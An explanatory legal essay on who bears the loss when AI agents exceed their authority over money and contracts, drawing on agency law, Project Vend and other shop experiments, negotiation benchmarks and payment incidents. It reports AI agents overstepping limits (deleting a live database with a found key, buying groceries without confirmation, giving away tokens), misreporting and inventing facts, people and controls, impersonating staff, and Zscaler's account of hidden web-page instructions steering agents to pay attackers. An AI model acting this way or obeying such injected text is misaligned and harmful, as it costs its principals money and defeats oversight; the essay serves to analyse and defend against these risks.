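# When an AI agent exceeds its authority over company money and contracts: who bears the loss

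## Authority, permissions and the parties to a dispute

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank connection. Companies now let AI agents place orders, accept suppliers' terms and send payments. Sometimes an AI agent commits its company to a deal or sends money against the company's wishes. The resulting disputes draw heavily on the law of agency, the rules that determine when one person's act counts as another's. Much of the legal difficulty arises because an AI agent is not an agent under those rules.

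Up to five parties can have money at stake. The company is the business that put the AI agent to work. The counterparty, usually a supplier, is the other side of the deal. A bank may have carried out a payment that the agent ordered. Another party is the developer of the AI, or the firm that sold it to the company. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, expect such firms to disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, as software firms already do. An insurer may have agreed to cover part of the loss.

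Whether a deal binds the company to the counterparty is a separate question from who finally bears the loss. In *Contracting By Agent*, a practising lawyer's guide to purchases by AI agents, Patel (2026) takes the questions in that order but warns that they affect each other, because the party least able to reconstruct what happened will tend to bear more of the cost. A company that has to honour a bad contract may have a claim to recover the loss from somebody else, such as the software seller or an insurer. A company that does not have to honour it may still lose money, because it has already paid and the supplier has since collapsed, or because the separate rules on bank payments do not require the payment to be reversed.

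### What a human employee can commit a company to

The usual American reference on agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that is not a statute but that courts often follow. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the principal agrees that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. In business, the principal is typically a company and the agent an employee.

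An agent has actual authority to bind a company when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the company has said or done, that the company wants the agent to do so. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a shop owner who hands an assistant five dollars for a cup of coffee. The assistant buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account. The assistant had express authority to buy the coffee, because the owner asked for it in words, but almost certainly had no authority to buy the machine.

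Most instructions leave gaps, which implied authority fills. It covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the task, as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. Nobody mentioned price and the matter was urgent, so the $150 courier probably falls within the implied authority. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), gives a version with a spending cap. The assistant may spend up to $100, spends $150, and has to cover the $50 difference personally.

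Implied authority can also cover some documents in a set but not others. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a 2009 case that Open Casebook reprints, a son had for years signed medical forms for his elderly mother. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers, including an agreement, labeled optional, to take any dispute to private arbitration. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not to waive her right to sue. An AI agent that accepts a supplier's standard terms raises much the same problem, since authority to buy a product need not extend to every clause that comes with it.

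Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the company said or did. The agent's own assurances do not count, nor do limits that the company kept to itself. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares two cases that show how far the doctrine reaches. In the first, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals that would show how faithful its recordings were. He had authority only to promise pay that depended on each recital's takings, but he hired the singers on the trade's ordinary unconditional terms. The company had to pay because nothing about the job would have led a singer to suspect such an unusual restriction.

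The outsider lost the other case, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006). A man whose email address carried Recovery Express's domain name bought scrap railcars from CSX, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address and shared its office with him. The court held that an email address shows some connection with a company but not which deals its holder may make, since otherwise a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president. Business cards and headed paper are insufficient for the same reason, but a job title does indicate what kind of business a person may do. CSX therefore could not recover the price of the railcars from Recovery Express.

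Without the doctrine, Desai and Riedl point out, companies could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. DeMott adds that apparent authority helps outsiders when an agent did have actual authority but the company regrets the deal, denies the authority and holds the evidence. The outsider does not have to prove what passed between the company and the agent. This protection seems at least as important with an AI agent, whose instructions and records the supplier will normally never have seen. Section 2334 of the California Civil Code limits it to people who relied on the appearance of authority in good faith and with ordinary care. A related rule, estoppel, can make a company liable even where it never presented anyone as its agent, if it carelessly let an outsider believe that someone had authority to act for it and the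 outsider was harmed by acting on that belief.

The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming an earlier act, which then takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. A company might ratify an unauthorised purchase by keeping and using the goods. But the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If software pays an invoice automatically before anyone at the company has heard of the contract, that payment would hardly meet the standard.

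An employee who exceeds their authority can also be personally liable. Under the California Civil Code's *Obligations Of Agents To Third Persons* (2007), anyone who acts as an agent warrants that they have the authority to do so. Someone who signs a written contract in a principal's name without believing in good faith that they have that authority is liable under it as if they were the principal. The warranty dates from 1872. Singapore Law Watch describes the same liability in Singapore. This liability matters most when the company is not bound by the contract, because the outsider can still sue the employee. The company also has claims against the employee, who may lose pay already earned.

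### Why a program is not a legal agent

None of those personal claims works against software. It owns nothing, no court can give judgment against it, and the prospect of liability does not restrain it as it would a person. A human agent is a sixth party who can be made to pay, even if they have little money, so when the agent is an AI, one or more of the other five parties must bear the whole loss.

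Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted in Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). Principal and agent must each be a person, which in law means anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. A corporation qualifies because legislation gives it that capacity. Programs lack it, and the comment classes them with the "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, compares them to a typewriter or a fax machine.

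On DeMott's account, a malfunction therefore does not change a company's liability for its software, even if neither the designer nor the user foresaw it. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was acting for their own purposes, but a company cannot use that defense for its software, just as it could not for a fax machine that sent the wrong page.

Powell thinks the comment is out of date. It describes the position only "at present" and was written with fixed-rule programs in mind, whereas newer systems respond to events that nobody anticipated. Powell would therefore recognise autonomous systems as persons, either directly or through a limited liability company that the software controls. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of a new article by DeMott, disagrees, arguing that legal personality comes from a legislature's decision, however complex the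 technology becomes. Mik also observes that an agent must be able to pay for the losses it causes, and so needs assets. This second point seems decisive for disputes over money, because a supplier gains little from the right to sue a program that has no money.

So when an AI agent accepts a contract, a court needs some other step that makes the acceptance the company's own. Lawyers call this step attribution. Statutes on automated contracts supply it in some cases. In others, the simplest argument is that the company acted through a tool, as it does when it sends a fax. According to Mik, DeMott's new article also accepts that apparent authority could be a basis for liability when a company presents a "non-person tool" to outsiders.

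Mik has two objections to this. The first is that if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway, so the doctrine adds nothing. The second is that apparent authority requires the outsider to see two parties, an agent and the party it acts for, whereas a customer using a shop's chatbot probably sees only the shop. The second objection is persuasive for chatbots but less so for a purchasing agent, which may identify itself to a supplier as the assistant of a named company. The choice of theory could also affect the outcome of a dispute. Apparent authority protects a supplier only if its belief was reasonable. The tool argument has no such condition, so a company would have to rely on ordinary contract law for any protection against a supplier who should have noticed a mistake.

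Borrowing from agency law also brings in rules that a company may not want, such as the rule that a principal is treated as knowing the material facts its agent knows. DeMott warns that if this rule applied to software, a company could be treated as knowing everything its AI agent had processed. That would include a supplier's clause that no employee had read.

According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it is still unclear how American courts will choose. They are unlikely to accept the argument that the software alone is to blame. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

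### Instructions and permissions

A company limits an AI agent through instructions and permissions, which often differ. The instructions are what the company has told the agent it may and may not do, usually in plain language. The permissions are what the passwords, keys and system settings technically let the agent do. A clerk with the key to the safe has permission in this sense to empty it, but has no authority to do so.

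Software records tend to show permissions, which are easy to mistake for authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent had clearance to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it. Patel likewise warns that a working login does not prove that the company intended the particular transaction. Frankfurt Kurnit, however, lists settings and permission toggles as possible evidence of express authority. The two positions are partly compatible, because a switch that somebody deliberately set to "may purchase" is a kind of instruction, while a password with broad default rights is very weak evidence of what anybody wanted.

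A supplier sees even less, because it sees only that the software logged in under the company's name, not the instructions. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the login itself could create apparent authority. Under the reasoning in *CSX*, a credential alone would prove only a connection to the company. But a login that the company obtained to place orders shows much more than an email address does, and begins to resemble the position in which Edison's company placed its agent.

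### How an AI agent comes to exceed its instructions

There are four common routes, and they put the parties in different positions.

The instructions may have been vague. Desai and Riedl cite a hypothetical from OpenAI researchers in which an AI agent is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. Less extreme misreadings are harder to judge, because a human agent who read a vague instruction reasonably would have had implied authority, and the company would have got what it asked for.

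The agent's permissions may have been wider than its instructions. Wide permissions seldom cause the error, but they determine how much damage it does. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a login problem in April 2026. The agent found a key to the firm's cloud hosting account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the volume holding the live database.

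The software may have acted on a fact that was wrong or invented. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy. An AI purchasing agent might similarly record a manager's approval when no manager gave one. The company can more naturally blame the developer for this kind of error than for one caused by the company's own loose wording.

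An outsider may also have manipulated the agent. In prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, invoice or email, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. Plain persuasion can work too. Customers of an experimental office shop run by an AI model talked it into selling goods at a loss. Who did the manipulating matters a great deal, because a supplier who tricked the agent can hardly claim to have relied on it in good faith, while a supplier who knew nothing of a stranger's trick is as innocent as the company.

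### A $180,000 contract

A hypothetical company buys its supplies through an AI agent. It has told the agent not to place any order above $10,000 or longer than 12 months without approval. But the agent's permissions are far wider than those instructions. It has a supplier-portal login that can accept terms and a bank credential with a daily limit of $250,000. Without asking anyone, the agent accepts a three-year software contract at $60,000 a year, $180,000 in all, and pays the first $60,000. The supplier does not know about the company's limits on the agent's authority.

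A human buyer with the same instructions would have had no actual authority to make this deal. California has a rule that can save the authorised part of an unauthorised deal if it separates cleanly from the rest, but it would not help the supplier, since even a single year costs six times the price limit. The supplier would have to argue that the buyer appeared to have authority, or rely on what the company did after it found out. If those arguments failed, it could sue the buyer. In the example, the supplier has no buyer to sue. It can make the first two arguments against the company, if a court will apply them to software at all, and it can also argue that the company acted through a tool.

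Whether the bank may treat the payment as the company's own is a separate question, which depends on banking rules and the company's agreement with the bank. The payment was less than a quarter of the daily limit, so the limit did not block it. If the contract binds the company, the company owes another $120,000 for software it did not want. If the contract is not binding, the company will want its $60,000 back, and the supplier loses a sale it believed it had made.

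## Project Vend: an AI that bought stock and made deals

The company with the $180,000 contract is imaginary, but in 2025 Anthropic gave one of its Claude models a real shop to run and recorded what the model agreed to. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The first phase lasted about a month. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses.

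### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the report on the first phase, reprints part of the instructions given to the agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. According to these instructions, the agent owned the business, had to make a profit on popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The reprinted text leaves the starting balance blank. The only spending limit in the passage was that orders should not greatly exceed what the machine and the storeroom could hold. The passage set no minimum price and included no list of permitted contracts.

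Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and for asking people at Andon Labs to restock the shop for an hourly fee. The tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

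Claudius therefore dealt with outside suppliers only through people, but it dealt with customers directly, and most of the trouble came from its sales. No real supplier ever held a contract that the agent had made, so the experiment is evidence of how such agents behave but did not test the law.

### Discounts, tungsten and an invented account

Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it then let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days. This is a mild form of manipulation by outsiders, since the customers mostly just asked. Anthropic suspected that the model's training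 as a helpful assistant made it grant requests too readily.

These discounts probably did not exceed Claudius's authority. Setting prices was its job, and Anthropic had given it a tool for doing so. A human shop manager with the same job would normally have implied authority to offer discounts, and the shop would have to honour even foolish ones. A company whose manager makes a bad decision within that authority has no obvious claim against the customers.

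The steepest fall in the shop's value came when Claudius bought a large number of tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for one as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost. The agent made a factual mistake by guessing a price. Vague instructions contributed, because a general order to make a profit does not specify that an agent should check the cost of each item before quoting.

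For a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up on the payment app Venmo. A customer who paid as the shop directed would have been blameless and would have a good argument that they had settled their bill, so the loss would probably fall on the shop. Anthropic reports no payments lost this way.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to look for another restocking service. It then said it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next day it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never happened. If a dispute arose later, a company that relied on the agent's notes to prove what a supplier had agreed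 to could be relying on invented facts.

The shop lost money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, although it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

### Bigger promises on other machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers a wider set of seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. More than 500 people had used them, and sales had passed $14,000. None of the agents, which ran on six models, had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon Labs.

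Some of these agents gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. Their permissions let them do more than their instructions allowed, as in the $180,000 example. Giving those discounts is a stronger case of exceeding authority than anything Claudius did with its discount codes. A customer who didn't know about the ban could still argue that an agent running the shop appeared to have authority to set its prices.

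The largest promise came from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 during a "happy hour" in which it sold everything for $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent first misread the request as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but agreed to give $50,000 of credit after the customer corrected it. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs put the direct loss at $49,000. The agent calculated the promotion's costs at about $493,345 and its revenue at $40. After someone questioned whether the shop could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

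Both the vague goal of making a profit and the customers' persuasion contributed to these deals. Whether a real shop could cancel such orders would depend largely on what the customers believed. It would have a fairly strong case for cancelling the sale of a truck for $1, because nobody could reasonably think that a vending machine business meant to offer that. Its case would be weaker for a 25% discount, which a shop might well offer, so plausible deals seem more likely than absurd ones to cost a company money.

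Another customer impersonated an Andon Labs employee. The agents could see only the display names of Slack users, so the customer created a profile identical to the employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs never placed the order, because a person still had to complete every purchase. This kind of human approval works even when the agent has been completely fooled, provided that the person checks the price.

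An agent may also invent the controls that are supposed to restrain it. When an Andon Labs employee asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, described a four-person pricing and finance team that did not exist and named every member. It added that at least two of them reviewed every price change. A supplier who asks an AI agent whether someone has approved the agent's order could get a similarly false answer, which would not help the supplier show apparent authority.

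### The second phase

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports much better results. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, keep records of customers and suppliers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It was still given no means of paying, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

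Anthropic found that forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. The agent had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which addressed the guessed prices of the first phase. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic had less success with a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which it appointed as chief executive with the power to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour also refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, where a discount would have given up only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money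 despite Seymour.

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses, so using one AI agent to approve another's purchases may not give a company an independent check. When an employee proposed that the shop fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January, neither agent saw a problem. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, $260 in all, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a federal law of 1958, bans such contracts. The agents had permission to negotiate the deal, but their instructions evidently did not cover which kinds of contract they could make.

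Vague instructions also explain why Claudius offered someone a job. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone. When a colleague pointed this out, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway.

Manipulation remained the hardest problem. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had backed a particular choice. Claudius believed the claim and, after more prompting, announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the actual head of the business. Anthropic had to restore Seymour to the role. A rule that purchases need the boss's approval gives little protection if a stranger can persuade the agent that someone else is the boss. Anthropic had added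 no new technical defences against such tricks, so the trial shows what better models and procedures achieve without them.

### Leases, staff and suppliers in 2026

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a later Andon Labs project, Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 under an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, so the landlord has an ordinary corporate tenant. It then gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers, but Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works there, with guaranteed pay.

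Luna's dealings with suppliers come closer to the $180,000 example. According to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Luna haggled with suppliers, ordered the stock, bought internet service from AT&T and signed up for waste collection. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, adds that it approved deals to sell art on consignment and made most of its daily decisions without human input. The post is weak evidence by itself, because earlier agents were unreliable when describing their own working arrangements.

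An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so the customer under these agreements must be Andon Labs or a company it controls. Andon Labs would find it hard to deny that Luna was free to make them. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, it told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. An employee with that brief and a company card would have very wide actual authority. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale, which was a poor purchase but probably well within its authority. The shop had not made a profit by August.

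That month Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the company as saying that Luna "needed a nudge". Andon Labs was legally responsible for the decision and, in practice, largely made it.

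Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and handed it to an agent called Mona, which arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for serving food and for outdoor seating. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays some of its orders, including 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. More seriously, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An outsider who receives such an email believes a particular person sent it and may never think to ask what the software was allowed to do.

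### How often agents break their limits when they negotiate

Controlled experiments give a better idea of frequency than single incidents, because they put many models through the same negotiation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another, each as both buyer and seller, over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had instructions to reject any price above its budget, and the seller had instructions never to go below cost. Negotiations lasted up to 30 rounds, and another model, GPT-4o, read each exchange and decided whether the two had made a deal.

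The researchers used 50 products and gave the buyer five different budgets for each. For a laptop with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. The lowest budget was deliberately set too low for a valid deal, since the buyer can spend at most $560 and the seller needs at least $700. Any deal at that budget means that at least one agent has broken its instructions.

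Some agents did break their limits. Buyers exceeded their budgets, sellers sold below cost, and some buyers paid more than the retail price even though they knew it. Buyers with large budgets also gave in sooner, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. So if a company tells a purchasing agent that it may spend up to $10,000, the agent may treat that figure partly as a price it can afford to pay.

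The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best buyer's average discount was only 2.6 percentage points larger than the worst buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. Zhu and colleagues estimated the wholesale costs with GPT-4o, so a sale "below cost" in their data breaks an instruction but might not be a loss for a real dealer.

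Those models are now old, but the newer results are not uniformly better. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested seller agents that negotiated with several possible buyers and were not allowed to sell below cost. The worst of the leading models tested did so in 38.3% of negotiations. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, specifically for this task. Before training, it sold below cost 7.5% of the time; afterwards, it never did in 256 negotiations. Training barely changed how often it closed a deal (70.7% against 73.7%) but raised its share of the available gain from about 19% to 77%. A general-purpose model's skill at other tasks is evidently a poor guide to whether it will respect a price limit, and specific training can help a great deal, at least in negotiations like those it trained on.

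Agents can also bargain badly while staying within their limits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared AI agents in supply-chain negotiations with a mathematical model of how two fully rational parties would bargain. The AI agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the rational parties. Once the researchers penalized delay, the agents captured 66.2% of the possible value, while the rational parties captured 96.4%. A company would bear this loss and could not claim that the agent had breached its instructions.

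For a company that buys through an AI agent, dishonest suppliers may matter more than hard bargainers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business, and all of them paid part of their purchasing budget to suppliers that defrauded them. Claude Opus 4.7 lost the smallest share and Qwen3.5-Plus the largest, more than 160 times as much. The exact ranking is unreliable because it depends on a few orders, and for 15 of the models the results varied between runs by more than their average. Losing money to fraud did not prevent a model from doing well overall, since the most profitable model ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud.

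Most of the money was lost after the agent had signed the deal, typically because a supplier delivered most of the goods but not all. A person approving such an order in advance would have seen a reasonable price and an apparently genuine supplier. To catch the fraud, the company would have to check the delivery before paying.

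## Payments no one approved: a grocery order, a crypto transfer and hidden instructions

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent no means of paying, so a person had to complete every purchase. An agent with a card or a cryptocurrency wallet can send money before anyone reviews the payment. Whether the agent's owner gets the money back depends largely on how the agent paid and who received it.

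### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Operator was an early AI agent from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It worked through its own web browser, and in February 2025 it was available to subscribers who paid $200 a month. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler, one of those subscribers, described using it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address.

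To search properly, Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services. He had saved credit cards in those accounts, so the logins also let the agent pay, though he didn't realize this at the time. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

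The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service and priority fees, a bag charge and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. A company that relied on the agent's report would have recorded the wrong amount.

Fowler had given Operator no actual authority to buy anything. Implied authority to compare prices might include filling a basket, since some shops show fees only at checkout, but it would hardly include paying. His instructions were reasonably clear, but Operator's permissions went well beyond them, which caused the problem, as in the $180,000 example.

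OpenAI required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only such case. It also promised to get better at detecting ambiguous situations in which the model should ask, which suggests that the safeguard relied on the model to identify when it needed approval. Such a safeguard fails whenever the model gets this wrong. A card that required Fowler to approve each charge on his phone would have stopped the order even if the model failed to ask.

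Fowler received his eggs and mentions no refund, so he apparently bore the cost. Instacart had little reason to doubt the order, which came through his own account and used his saved card. He could have tried to dispute the charge, but he had handed over the login himself. OpenAI admitted the failure, but Fowler reports no offer to pay. Nobody is likely to sue over $31.43, so small losses like this will tend to stay with the agent's user even when the developer admits its product failed.

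### Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens

A year later, a software developer known as pashpashpash gave an agent much more freedom and a much larger sum. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* describes how the developer set up an agent called Lobstar Wilde with a wallet containing $50,000, a Twitter account and access to cryptocurrency trading, and told it to be itself and have fun. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a more definite task, turning the $50,000 into $1 million. The difference would matter in a legal dispute, because an agent told to make a profit has much less authority to give money away than one told to amuse itself.

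Strangers soon created a memecoin named after the agent. Memecoins are cryptocurrency tokens that usually have no business behind them, and their price depends on how much attention they attract. The strangers gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, and a fee from each trade. When people begged from the agent on Twitter, it would often buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to them and post something mocking.

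The accident began with a software fault. A tool name longer than 200 characters ended up in the agent's conversation history, and the AI model's provider rejected every request that contained it. The developer had to start a new session, which wiped any information stored only in the old conversation. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation. It had no such step for a crash, so the agent never saved a record of the 52 million tokens.

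The developer then told the agent to read its old messages. From these it relearned its habit of giving tokens to beggars, but it did not work out what was already in the wallet. A Twitter user asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token and then checked the balance, which was 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all to the user.

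Nobody had hacked the agent. The story about the uncle was probably invented, but the person telling it had asked for $320 and received far more because the agent made an error. According to the developer, the agent had authority to make gifts but got the amount wrong, like a clerk who adds several zeros to a cheque.

#### What the tokens were worth

pashpashpash put the loss at $450,000, while ForkLog put it at about $250,000. Valuations like these normally multiply the number of tokens by the current market price. But that price comes from recent trades, which may be small, and only a few buyers may be willing to pay it. Once a large seller has used up their offers, the next tokens go to people who bid less, and the price keeps falling as the sale continues. According to SolanaFloor, another cryptocurrency site, the recipient sold everything for about $40,000, less than a tenth of the developer's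 figure. Publicity about the accident later raised the price, and at that price the same tokens would have been worth almost $550,000.

The size of the loss therefore depends on how it is measured. The developer had paid about $300 for the newly bought tokens and nothing for the rest. Selling the whole holding at once would probably have brought in about the $40,000 the recipient got, although a patient seller might have done better. The ridicule also prompted trading, which earned the agent fees. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what the developer had put in. A company claiming $450,000 from an insurer or a software supplier on similar facts would probably face a long dispute over the amount.

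Getting the tokens back would also have been hard. Cryptocurrency transfers don't go through a bank, so a sender generally needs the recipient's cooperation or a court order. Many legal systems require people to return money they received by mistake, and someone who asked for $320 might struggle to explain keeping 52 million tokens, but the recipient could reply that this agent was famous for giving money away. pashpashpash describes no attempt at recovery, so the loss, whatever its true size, stayed with the agent's owner. A claim against the makers of OpenClaw would have been weak from the start, because the developer was running an old version and a newer one had apparently fixed the fault.

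The wallet needed a limit on the size of each transfer, enforced outside the agent so that it would still apply when the agent lost its memory. A spending limit would not have prevented this payment, since the agent spent only about $300.

### Hidden instructions in web pages

Outsiders can also cause a payment on purpose. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, with no firm technical barrier between them. Developers train models to treat a page as information, not orders, but the training sometimes fails. If the agent follows an instruction that an attacker has put on a page, it uses the passwords, cards and other credentials the company gave it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal them. Security engineers call a program that uses its powers for the wrong person in this way a "confused deputy".

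The resulting payment looks genuine to a bank or supplier because the login is valid. Lee (2026), a lawyer writing in the Korean newspaper column *AI & LAW*, expects disputes after such attacks to depend on whether the company took precautions in proportion to the risk and whether excessive permissions made the damage worse. He is mainly concerned with personal data, but the same questions seem likely to arise when the agent has sent money.

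In July 2026 the security company Zscaler documented a live example in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Attackers had built a website that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software, and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding problem would be likely to find it. Hidden text on the site blamed an error on a missing licence key and directed the agent to buy one for $3. The attackers placed some of this text beyond the edge of the screen, where software would read it but people would not see it. They put more in a block of data that normally tells search engines what a page is about. An agent may trust this data more than ordinary text. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers' wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displayed a fake key.

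The small price makes the fraud harder to stop. Amit Banker, a Zscaler research director quoted by SC Media, suspects that the attackers chose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A $10,000 limit like the one in the $180,000 example would not block these payments. The price also weakens any argument that the agent lacked authority, because a human programmer whose employer had asked for a fix might well have implied authority to buy a $3 licence. The company's better argument is that the seller deceived its agent. Fraud would normally entitle the company to its money back, but it would have to find the fraudster to recover it.

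Zscaler tested the page on an agent it had built with tools for browsing and making payments. The agent had no spending limit, and the test used no real money. Of the 26 models Zscaler tried, four made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows that the technique can work, but not whether the attackers have made money from it. Their wallet had received payments, but these were all larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Card payments would not have appeared in the wallet.

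A second site that Zscaler found impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained no request for money, but it had hidden instructions for AI models to rank it as the official site. When Zscaler gave the models the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. Companies that pay suppliers could similarly use a separate system to compare each payee with a list of bank details that staff have already checked. An agent fooled by a false invoice could then pay only someone on the list.

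If a bank made the payment, the company may ask the bank for a refund. Whether it gets one depends on the rules that a court applied to unauthorised transfers in *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth*, and on the account terms. Since autumn 2026, some account terms have made customers responsible for their agents.

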